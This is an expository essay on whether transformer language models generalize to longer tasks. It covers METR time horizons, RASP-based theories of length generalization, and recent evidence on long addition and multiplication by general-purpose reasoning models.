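METR's tasks, Olympiad problems and long sums all have answers that someone can check, often automatically, so developers can use them to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Good judgement about which research question to pursue is harder to reward. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

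Ordinary work shows a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two topped Epoch's index of general capability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have published on the length of tasks that models complete in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figures are conversions from Epoch's index, not direct measurements by METR, and critics have questioned whether the index is the right measure. Even if the true ratio were several times smaller, it would be a mistake to read METR's hours as hours of office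 work.

A large gap doesn't by itself refute the trend view. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, starting from different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as on the benchmarks, they would be only about a year and a half behind. If they grow more slowly, the delay keeps growing. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, though four months is a short time to judge a trend.

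## The mechanistic view, that success can be predicted from task and architecture

Sceptics and trend forecasters both start from test scores, while other researchers study the task and the network to work out whether a transformer could learn a procedure that works at every length. On this view, a failure or a rising curve is informative only once one knows why the model failed, which researchers can sometimes work out before training anything. A model that can't match digits in the same column will probably still fail at ten times the size, but it may succeed as soon as someone labels the columns.

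### A programming language for transformers

Researchers use RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, to reason about what a transformer can easily compute. A RASP program takes in a sequence and returns one of the same length, as a transformer does. It has two main kinds of instruction. One changes each item separately, for example by adding 1 to every number. The other imitates attention by selecting, at each position, the earlier positions that meet some condition and averaging the values there. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

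Some RASP programs describe computations that a transformer could carry out in principle but would hardly ever learn. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version in 2023, RASP-L, in which each line needs at most one layer. Its main restriction is that a program can check which of two tokens comes first, or move one place along, but can't do other arithmetic on position numbers, such as halving one to find the middle of a question. A model that learned to halve position numbers on 20-token inputs would have no natural way to do it on 50-token ones.

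### The conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on short problems will probably solve longer ones under three conditions:

1. Realizability: a single transformer, with the same weights throughout, can do the task at every length.
2. Simplicity: a short RASP-L program describes that solution.
3. Diversity: the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer problems.

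The idea behind the conjecture is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, as in Kripke's puzzle, and this tendency would explain which one the model learns.

Counting meets all three conditions. The model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program can do this by finding the start marker, reading the two numbers after it and comparing the second with the last number written. If they match, the program stops. Otherwise it writes the next number. None of these steps depends on the length of the list. Models trained on lists of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on lists of 100. They had seen the numbers in training, where lists could start and end anywhere from 0 to 155. When all the training lists had the same length, the models did not generalize at all.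 A rule such as "stop after 50 numbers" would have fitted that data just as well.

Ordinary addition fails the second condition. To match digits with the same place value, a program has to do arithmetic on positions, which RASP-L forbids. Index hints remove the need for that arithmetic, and reversing the digits simplifies the carry. With the hints, a program for the usual digit order also exists, but it is much longer than the one for reversed digits.

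The difference showed up on the hardest sums, in which a carry runs through every column. With hints and reversed digits, most models trained on more than 40 digits were perfect at 50, but with hints and the usual order, none generalized. Another remedy, based on the third condition, was to include many more long carries in the training data. Models trained this way generalized in the usual order too, even on the hardest sums.

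### Testing the conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues sorted seven tasks by whether they could write a short program for them, then tested trained models on inputs 10 longer than any in training. Models did well on the four tasks with programs (counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying a string without repeated symbols) and badly on the three without (addition, parity, and copying a string with repeated symbols).

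To a person, copying a string in which no symbol repeats looks almost the same as copying a string of only *a*'s and *b*'s. In the first task, the model can find the current symbol in the original and write whatever comes after it. In the second, each letter appears many times, so the model has to keep track of its exact place.

Researchers already knew that addition and parity were hard for transformers, so predicting that they would be hard did little to test the conjecture. The experiments that changed a task are better evidence. A short program can solve parity if the model writes a running tally and the digits have index hints, and every model trained this way on up to 40 digits was perfect at 50. For the task of finding the most common symbol, the researchers designed written steps that look natural to a person but need a more complicated program than the task itself. These steps made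 the models worse, as the conjecture predicts and contrary to the view that written steps always help.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues call their conjecture "phenomenological". It describes which tasks generalize, but does not claim that a trained model contains the RASP-L program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) has since provided some evidence that trained models sometimes do contain such programs. Its method recovered short, readable programs from small models that generalized to longer inputs, but not from models that failed to generalize.

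Two other limits matter more for forecasting. The conjecture doesn't indicate *how far* a model will generalize, and there is no practical way to find the shortest program that fits a set of data. If researchers can't think of a short program, there may be none, or they may not have looked hard enough.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses that last problem by using C-RASP, a fully specified language in which one can prove that no program exists for a task. C-RASP programs mainly count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts, for instance to decide whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s. No C-RASP program computes parity, because the language can count the ones but can't test whether the count is odd.

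Their main theorem concerns an idealized learner that receives every input up to length $n/2$ and selects, from the transformers that get all of them right, one that is close to the simplest. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for every $n$ above some threshold the selected transformer is also right on all inputs up to length $n$. The theorem covers transformers with absolute position labels or no position labels.

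Huang and colleagues also proved that addition is outside this class. Suppose Alice sees the first half of an input and Bob sees the second. For any task in the class, Alice can send Bob everything he needs in a message of about $C \log N$ bits, where $N$ is the length of her half and $C$ is fixed for the task. The message consists mostly of totals, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of bits. But if Alice holds one number and Bob the other, Bob needs every digit of Alice's number to work out the sum, so doubling the length of the numbers doubles the length of the message. The same argument shows that copying arbitrary strings is also outside the class.

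The theory doesn't guarantee success on tasks outside the class, but it doesn't prove that a model will fail on them at twice its training length either. The evidence for failure comes from experiments. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The results matched the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize. Models generalized on the 13 languages that have programs and failed on the other four.

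One of the four failures was on the simple task of checking whether the last letter other than *e* is a *b*. Standard measures of a language's complexity were much worse at predicting which languages the models would get wrong. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same division with training lengths of up to 200 and test lengths of up to 500, and also with different random starting weights.

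### How long the training examples must be

The theorem guarantees success above some threshold but does not specify it. A threshold of a million symbols would make the guarantee useless in practice. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) therefore asked how long the training examples must be for a rule of a given complexity. They assumed a learner that sees every example up to that length and chooses the simplest rule that fits.

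A learner that prefers small machines could identify a machine with $c$ internal states from strings of length at most $2c - 2$. Parity needs only two states, so strings of at most two bits would be enough. Parity is hard for transformers because a task can be simple for such a machine without being simple for a transformer.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives bounds on the training length that suffices for transformers with one or two layers to handle longer inputs. This length grows with the size of the vocabulary and with the distance over which exact position matters. The bounds rest on a "simulation argument". If every long input has a short counterpart for which both the model and the correct rule give nearly the same output as for the long one, then a model that is right on all the short inputs must be nearly right on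 the long ones. For example, if the task is to compare how often two letters occur, seven *a*'s and three *b*'s can stand in for 700 and 300. A 100-digit sum has no such short substitute, because every digit matters.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved a limit on this programme. For C-RASP programs with two or more layers, no computable formula can take the size of the program and give a training length that guarantees length generalization. The same holds for transformers that don't round numbers inside attention.

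The proof uses systems of equations, such as $x \cdot y = z$, whose solutions must be whole numbers. A two-layer program can check whether the letter counts in a string solve a given system. It differs from a program that rejects every string only if the system has a solution, and the first string on which they differ may be extremely long. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a solution exists. A formula for the safe training length would provide such an algorithm, because one could check every string up to that length for a solution.

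| Kind of rule | Training length that guarantees generalization | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with $c$ states | $2c - 2$ | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer C-RASP with constants up to about $T$ | Proportional to $T^2$ at most | Chen and colleagues |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP with $K$ heads | $T$ raised to a power proportional to $K$ | Chen and colleagues |
| Two-layer C-RASP in general | No computable bound | Yang and colleagues |
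| Transformer that rounds all its numbers | Exponential in the size of the model | Yang and colleagues |

The impossibility result covers the worst case over all rules, so it doesn't rule out a transformer learning a particular rule, such as counting. Computers round numbers, which puts real transformers nearer the last row. But the length in that row is exponential in model size, so for a model with billions of parameters it is too large to help anyone choose training data.

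Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, considered the number of training examples as well as their length. In one of their tasks, a model has to decide whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. No string of 14 letters can contain them all. Random strings of 15 letters do so about three times in a million, and random strings of 60 letters do so 78% of the time. A few long examples can therefore be more useful for training than a huge number of short ones, and the experiments confirmed this when the total amount of training text was the same. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't yet give realistic numbers for particular tasks and models.

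Some failures may therefore occur because the training problems were too short. A developer who sees no generalization after training on a million short problems might conclude that the model can't learn the rule, when a thousand longer problems would have been enough. The addition recipe that combined index hints with FIRE fits this pattern, since it worked only once the training sums were long enough, although the theorems don't cover it.

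### Written steps and pretrained models

In principle, a transformer that writes out its steps can carry out any computation. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved that with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, such a transformer is guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs only for problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems at any input length, as long as the circuit can get wider. Tracking five objects through a long series of shuffles is probably not in TC⁰.

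The trouble comes from two operations: copying long strings from the model's earlier working, and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues solved the first with signposts, unique markers for each place that work like index hints. For the second, they had the model record each change along with the old value, such as "0 to 1". The model can then get the current value by counting. If a cell started at 0 and has changed from 0 to 1 once more than from 1 to 0, it now holds a 1. They proved that with an unlimited supply of signposts, the guarantee extends to anything a computer can compute.

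They tested this on small models trained on problems up to length 30. With signposts, the models could handle shuffling problems 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further. These figures come from the best three runs, which the researchers chose partly by performance on longer problems. The same ideas helped three open general-purpose models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. These models were much better at stating a variable's final value without writing any steps when comments in the code gave the old and new value at every change.

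Theory developed for small models may not apply to large ones trained on vast amounts of text. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this with retrieval and copying tasks. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 200. It stayed perfect on every task that has a C-RASP program and got worse on all the others.

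The theory did less well on larger models that were only prompted. Llama and Qwen models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly at lengths of up to 50, though the theory gives no guarantee for this task. They had trouble finding the symbol next to the *first* occurrence of a repeated one, which the theory classes as learnable. Someone using the theory to predict their scores would have been wrong on both tasks, although neither result strictly contradicts it. Nobody outside the companies knows what lengths these models trained on, and a model may never have been trained on a task that it could easily learn.

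The theory was better at predicting *where* errors would occur. Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to copy passages of meaningless Latin about 500 tokens long. Nearly all the mistakes began just after a token that appeared more than once with different continuations, which is where a model that looks up earlier occurrences of a token would continue from the wrong one.

### Forecasts of the form "this will fail until X changes"

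A forecaster who accepts this view can make conditional predictions. In 2023, they might have predicted that a transformer trained on ordinary sums with standard position labels would fail on much longer ones, even with a larger model or more short sums, unless it was given information about which digits share a column. Index hints supplied that information the same year, and position coupling and Abacus embeddings supplied it more efficiently in 2024. The table gives similar forecasts for other tasks, along with changes that worked in experiments.

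| Task on longer inputs | Why the model fails | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | It can't find the digits that share a column | Column labels |
| Parity | It can't update a running tally in a single pass | A written tally and index hints |
| Copying | Repeated symbols make it lose its place | Symbols that never repeat |
| Tracking shuffled objects with written steps | It can't reliably find earlier entries or the latest values | Signposts and a record of each change |

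Such a forecast has to name the change in advance. Otherwise the forecaster can attribute any later success to whatever was different about the new model. It should also list changes that *won't* be enough, since a success after one of those would show that the forecast was wrong. In 2021 experiments with T5, a larger model didn't help after training on short sums, as the forecast for addition implies, but the largest model did best after training on the longest sums. A flat prediction that size never helps would therefore have failed, although the theorems don't apply to T5, which has a different design and had already trained on ordinary text.

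The mechanism also doesn't indicate when anyone will make the change. If $X$ is the event that someone makes it before a given date, and $S$ is success by that date, then

$$P(S) = P(X)\,P(S \mid X) + (1 - P(X))\,P(S \mid \text{not } X)$$

Understanding why a model fails helps a forecaster estimate its chance of success with the change and without it. Suppose those estimates are 80% and 5%. If the change has a 10% chance of happening, the overall chance of success is 12.5%, and if it has a 90% chance, the overall chance is 72.5%. Whether the change happens depends almost entirely on whether anyone knows what to change, what it would cost and whether anyone wants the result. The trend view is more useful for estimating this, since the rate at which developers have removed past obstacles is some evidence of how soon they will remove the next.

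The larger gap in the mechanistic view is open-ended reasoning. Every test described here used a task with an exact rule that researchers could write down and analyse. Nobody has written a RASP-L program for choosing a research question or finding a new proof, or shown that none exists, so forecasters could not use the theory to anticipate the mathematical results of 2026.

The mechanistic view can still apply to parts of open-ended work. Coding assistants, for example, have to copy commit hashes, the long strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program. Veitsman and colleagues warn that copying errors could cause bugs, and suggest giving models a copying tool. A forecaster could reasonably predict that an assistant without one will occasionally miscopy a long string, even with no idea whether the program it writes will be any good.

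## Whether general-purpose models still fail at long arithmetic

The best general-purpose models can now add 100-digit numbers and multiply 20-digit ones if they can reason at length before answering. They still make mistakes on longer sums, and there is little evidence that they can do long arithmetic without writing out the steps. Sceptics and trend forecasters can each cite a recent study that seems to support them, largely because the studies allowed the models very different amounts of reasoning.

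### Asking for the answer alone

The most detailed evidence of failure comes from *AI-rithmetic*, a February 2026 study in which Bie and colleagues at Google asked leading models to give only the answers to sums of up to 100 digits. They set 100 random sums at each length and counted a reply as correct if any number in it was right. Even with this lenient marking, most of the models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

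Two kinds of mistake explain most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number by one place gives an answer that begins 567900. In a borderline carry error, the model carries from a column that adds to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds to 10, as when it answers 20 for 11 + 19. They account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's mistakes were borderline carry errors, while most of the other two models' were misalignments.

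Small laboratory transformers have trouble with the same two things, so a forecaster who knew that research could have predicted the kinds of mistakes these much larger models would make, though not how many. This supports the mechanistic view. The prediction fits GPT-5 less well, since more than a third of its errors were of neither kind.

GPT-5 also did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that they divided evenly into its three-digit tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in a similar way, most often misaligned numbers by three digits. The Gemini models, which process one digit at a time, typically misaligned them by one. The models seem to misalign numbers by a whole token. Single-digit tokens don't solve the problem, because the models that use them tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

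Bie and colleagues don't report a reasoning setting or token limit for any model, so readers can't tell how much reasoning they allowed. Models such as GPT-5 can write a long chain of thought that the user never sees, even when told to write just the answer. The pattern of errors suggests that GPT-5 did little step-by-step work, since a model that wrote out every column would have no obvious reason to do better at multiples of three. But this is a guess, so the study is best read as showing what people got in 2025 when they asked for a bare answer.

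### The same problems with more and less reasoning

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly by giving the same problems to models that reason at length and models that reason little or not at all. They tested eight leading models on numbers of up to 15 significant digits, including decimals. Both groups did very well on addition. The second group did very poorly on multiplication, where results improved only when models could write many reasoning tokens.

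The difference between the two tasks makes sense, because looking one column ahead is enough for most digits of a sum, while no shortcut works as well for the middle digits of a product. The long reasoning used many tokens, though, between 5,000 and 30,000 for a single calculation on the harder tasks.

In 2025, reasoning models were still less accurate at arithmetic with longer numbers. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with thinking switched on, usually with 200 problems at each length. Accuracy fell with length both in addition and in multiplying 7869 by increasingly long numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary sums were erratic, apparently because it used different methods at different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one digit-by-digit method, its accuracy declined smoothly, like that of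 the other models.

All three models did worse on binary addition than on decimal addition, although the binary rule has only eight cases and the decimal rule has 200. Their training data probably contained fewer binary numbers than decimal ones. It may also be harder to keep track of position in a long string of only two symbols.

### From four-digit products to 20-digit ones

Successive reasoning models have multiplied longer and longer numbers. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that OpenAI's o1 had trouble with numbers of more than nine digits, whereas GPT-4o had struggled with four-digit numbers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports tests of another early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on 40 pairs of numbers at each size, with six attempts at each pair. The model was always right when both numbers had up to six digits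 and almost always wrong when they had more than 12, however long its chain of thought.

An informal test on the website *LLM Mental Math* (2025), updated in June 2026, seems to show further progress. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got 35 out of 35 multiplications right, including the hardest, which multiplies two nine-digit numbers. A year earlier, no model had been marked right on that one. But the 35 trials covered only seven different products, each tried five times, and those seven have been public since 2025. The earlier failures on the hardest product are also suspect, because the marking program had rounded the correct answer and would have marked a model wrong even if it got every digit right.

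Much better evidence comes from a test on 31 October 2026. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) compared ten language models on 220 new problems after fixing the scoring rule. The problems were 20 sums at each of five lengths, from ten to 1,000 digits, and 20 products at each of six lengths, from two to 20 digits. The leading models ran at a high reasoning setting, with up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The table shows some of the models' scores out of 20 at four of these lengths.

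| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

DeepSeek's models show the change most clearly. R1 almost always failed beyond 12 digits, and its successor multiplied every pair of 20-digit numbers correctly. By the school method, multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400. The best models went from struggling with four-digit numbers to reliably multiplying 20-digit numbers in about two years, which is the sort of progress to expect if the trend view is right.

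Many of the low scores reflect the token limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 18 of the 1,000-digit sums, but in 17 of those it ran out of tokens before it finished. Gemini also ran out of tokens in eight of its 11 failures at that length. A higher limit might well have raised both scores.

The mistakes of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are more worrying for a user because the models finished their answers with plenty of tokens left, and the wrong answers looked just like the right ones. The wrong answers differed from the correct sums in between 1 and 637 digits. A single wrong digit could be an ordinary slip, but hundreds more likely mean that the model dropped or repeated a digit, which shifted all the digits on one side of it.

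The three strongest models made five errors on 300-digit sums and none on 20-digit products, even though the products take more steps by the school method. The number of steps therefore can't be the only difficulty. Keeping track of position in a very long number still seems to be a separate problem, as it was for the small transformers.

Twenty problems at each length is also a small sample. A model that is right 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. The results show that the leading models no longer commonly fail at 100 digits when they reason, but not that failure is rare enough to ignore.

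### What brought the improvement

GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score on 100-digit sums improves on GPT-5's results in *AI-rithmetic*, but it doesn't show that a year of progress fixed addition, because the second test used both a newer model and a high reasoning setting. GPT-5 would probably have made some of the same improvement if it had been allowed to reason for longer.

Better tokenization can't explain that part, because GPT-5 uses the same tokens whether it reasons or not. Models can also work with individual digits to some extent when a token contains several. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3, which reads 347 as a single token, has largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of the answer. While the model was computing 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with activity recorded during 261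 + 512 = 773. This tended to change only the last digit of the answer, giving 573. In their earlier study of carries, Baeumel and colleagues found that Llama 3 relies on the same one-column lookahead as models that read one digit at a time. Tokenization affects where models make mistakes, but changing it wouldn't remove the need to look ahead for carries.

Written steps clearly help with multiplication, provided the model can finish them. The smallest model in Mohsenvand's comparison, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 23 of the 220 problems right when it answered directly and only three when it reasoned first. In the other 217 cases, it was still writing when it reached the token limit.

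Reinforcement learning probably helped models make better use of written steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a simple version of this in transformers trained on multiplication problems, only some of which included the working. When a model always chose the most likely next token, it got almost nothing right. But when the researchers sampled its replies at random, accuracy in some runs was close to the share of training examples that included the working, which suggests that the model could already multiply when it wrote out the steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, and the replies grew longer and accuracy rose to 100%. Reinforcement learning worked only if the model had begun to succeed during its earlier training.

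On this account, reinforcement learning can make a test score jump suddenly by getting a model to regularly use a method it had used only occasionally. It is harder to establish whether this also explains the progress from o1 to GPT-6.1 Sol, because companies changed model size, data and training methods together, and may also have included more arithmetic practice.

Code tools explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did so well in *AI-rithmetic*, but they probably don't explain the scores in October 2026. A model that had run a program would be very unlikely to get hundreds of digits wrong in a sum. Kreitner and colleagues told their models not to use calculators, but acknowledge that they couldn't check whether the proprietary models used them.

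### Whether the laboratory repairs reached released models

No released general-purpose model is known to use Abacus embeddings, position coupling or any other encoding that labels digits by column. Companies publish little about the design of their best models, so one of them may use such an encoding without saying so. But such an encoding isn't needed to explain the improvement so far.

Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, gives one reason why developers might not have adopted these repairs. Changes that work well for small models trained from scratch often can't be applied to a large model after its initial training. A developer would have to build them in from the start, as Meta did when it chose three-digit tokens for Llama 3. Kreitner and colleagues propose a more radical change, in which a single token represents an entire number in the binary format that computers use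 for decimals. This let small models learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly, but it too requires training with the new encoding. Developers may also see little reason to redesign a model for arithmetic if it can already calculate accurately by running code.

The idea behind the repairs can still help a released model when it is put in the prompt. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 7869 became $7x^3 + 8x^2 + 6x + 9$. This labeled each digit with its place, much like the index hints that helped small transformers add. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. This is good evidence for the mechanistic view, because targeting a suspected cause of the errors improved accuracy more than switching to a stronger model did.

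Another approach is to add the missing machinery to a trained model. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) gave this task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using two small versions of Qwen2.5. When it answered directly, the larger version got at most 2% of sums right at 17 digits or more. Fine-tuning it on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits led to the usual drop in accuracy on sums longer than those in training, from 91.5% at up to 12 digits to 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits and zero at 21 to 30.

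The agent instead wrote new attention heads and neurons directly into the network, without training them on examples. It could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits, though it could ask for overall scores at longer lengths. In all ten official sessions, the repaired model got every test sum right at every length up to 30 digits. However, a run of five to eight columns that each add to 9 can make the repairs fail, depending on the session. Such runs are rare in random sums, so the test didn't reveal the problem.

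This result somewhat weakens sceptics' objection that the laboratory repairs depended on human insight, because an AI system wrote the repair for a model that other people had already trained. But the system had a manual of lessons from earlier sessions, and the task has a rule that everyone knows. The result is weaker evidence about tasks whose rule nobody can state.

### What "solved" means in each setting

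Researchers can get small models trained from scratch to add much longer numbers than those in their training data by labelling the columns. Getting an ordinary transformer to discover the columns from plain sums remains unsolved. These results best support the mechanistic view, since the successful designs supplied the information that the failing models lacked.

General-purpose models that answer directly had not solved long arithmetic as of GPT-5's generation. Newer models may do better, but the October 2026 results can't show it because the leading models all used reasoning. In this setting, the sceptics are right to warn that a model that is good at short problems may be poor at slightly longer ones. Their stronger claim, that the model lacks the rule, doesn't follow as easily. Hardly anyone can multiply two 15-digit numbers in their head, and people who can't may still understand multiplication.

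When they write out their steps, the leading models have solved long arithmetic for random numbers of the lengths most people will ever need, a result that best supports the trend view. Someone who said in 2024 that reasoning models would always break down beyond nine digits would have been wrong within two years. Models that run code can handle much longer numbers, and Ni recommends tools where reliability matters. Success with tools is relevant to forecasts about products, but not to forecasts about what the network itself can compute.

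"Solved" can also mean that a system is right on every problem, however long. Testing alone can't establish this for a model that reads its own earlier steps. Mohsenvand proved that for any finite set of tests, one can construct such a model that passes them all but makes an error on a longer problem. This is Kripke's puzzle applied to the tests instead of the training data.

Mohsenvand's system avoids this problem by limiting the model's input. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-0.8B processes three cells of a written calculation at a time, and an ordinary program records its output and moves to the next cells. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur, so Mohsenvand checked the model's output for every one. If the surrounding program is correct, the system's arithmetic is exact at any length, and it got all 220 problems in the comparison right. A version trained for conversation could start this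 procedure on its own, but on word problems it set up the wrong calculation about 7% of the time.

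## Whether errors on long problems are failures of reasoning or of execution

The leading models in Mohsenvand's October 2026 test made more mistakes on 1,000-digit sums than on 100-digit ones, even though they reasoned first. A model could lose accuracy on longer sums because it never learned a rule that works at every length, or because it has the rule and sometimes slips while carrying it out. The difference matters for forecasting because slips should become rarer as models get more accurate, and developers can catch many of them by checking the work, but checking won't supply a missing rule.

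### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its step accuracy, however the other steps went, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. The horizon length $H_s$ is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to $s$. Setting $p^{H_s} = s$ and taking logarithms gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The table shows the horizon for an even chance of success, $s = 0.5$.

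| Step accuracy | Errors per 10,000 steps | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 |

If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in slides for a talk at Harvard to argue that models which write one token after another are "doomed" (LeCun, 2024). In posts from March 2023, reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can make $e$ smaller but wrote that one "simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He repeated the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and Brown University (2026) reports that he still considers the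 approach essentially a dead end.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws the hopeful conclusion from the same formula that small gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. If step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, the horizon doubles from 69 steps to 138, and a further rise of a quarter of a point, to 99.75%, doubles it again. Exponential growth of the kind METR measured in its time horizon is therefore compatible with shrinking gains on short tests.

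The two arguments are compatible. LeCun keeps the error rate fixed and makes the answer longer, while Sinha and colleagues lower the error rate and ask how much longer the answer can get. A forecaster needs to know how fast the error rate will fall, which the formula doesn't give.

### What a gradual decline in addition can show

When models add numbers, they often make mistakes on borderline carries, which are columns where the two digits add to 9 or 10. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, ten add to 9 and nine add to 10, so about 19% of the columns in a random sum are borderline, or about 19 in a 100-digit sum. If a model gets 1% of these columns wrong and makes no other mistakes, it gets $0.99^{19}$, or roughly 83%, of 100-digit sums right. On the same assumptions, it would get 96% of 20-digit sums and 15% of 1,000-digit sums right.

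Such a gradual decline is compatible with knowing the rule, but it's poor evidence that the model knows it. An adder that carries only when a column's own digits add to 10 or more has the wrong rule, because it fails to carry when a column adds to 9 and receives a carry from the right. This case comes up in about 5% of columns, so the adder would get about 65% of 10-digit sums right, 40% of 20-digit sums and less than 1% of 100-digit sums. An adder that knew the rule but slipped at random on just under 5% of columns would have similar scores. Setting the same sum twice could help tell the two apart, because the adder with the wrong rule would make the same mistake both times.

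A sudden drop, like GPT-3's on multiplication in "Faith and Fate", is better evidence of a missing rule.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tried to measure execution alone. They gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It didn't have to work out a method or remember any facts from training.

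The models answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, more than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, contained a mistake. If its error rate were constant, it would have to make a mistake on at least one turn in 22 to produce this result, far more often than its first-turn accuracy suggested.

Models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs when they had to do only one of these. They did somewhat worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and much worse when they also had to look up the numbers. Most of the errors seem to have come from keeping track of the total while doing something else.

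Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell during a run, so old mistakes can't explain the decline by themselves. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers and varied the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, but the loss shrank with model size and nearly vanished in models with more than 200 billion parameters. When the history contained errors, the models made more new ones, including the largest models.

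Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They say it happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, they were about as accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The researchers also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, which may have helped them approach each turn afresh. Models that didn't reason also improved when the researchers deleted old turns. Telling models to check their previous total was less reliable, because the checks used a lot of text and sometimes contained arithmetic errors.

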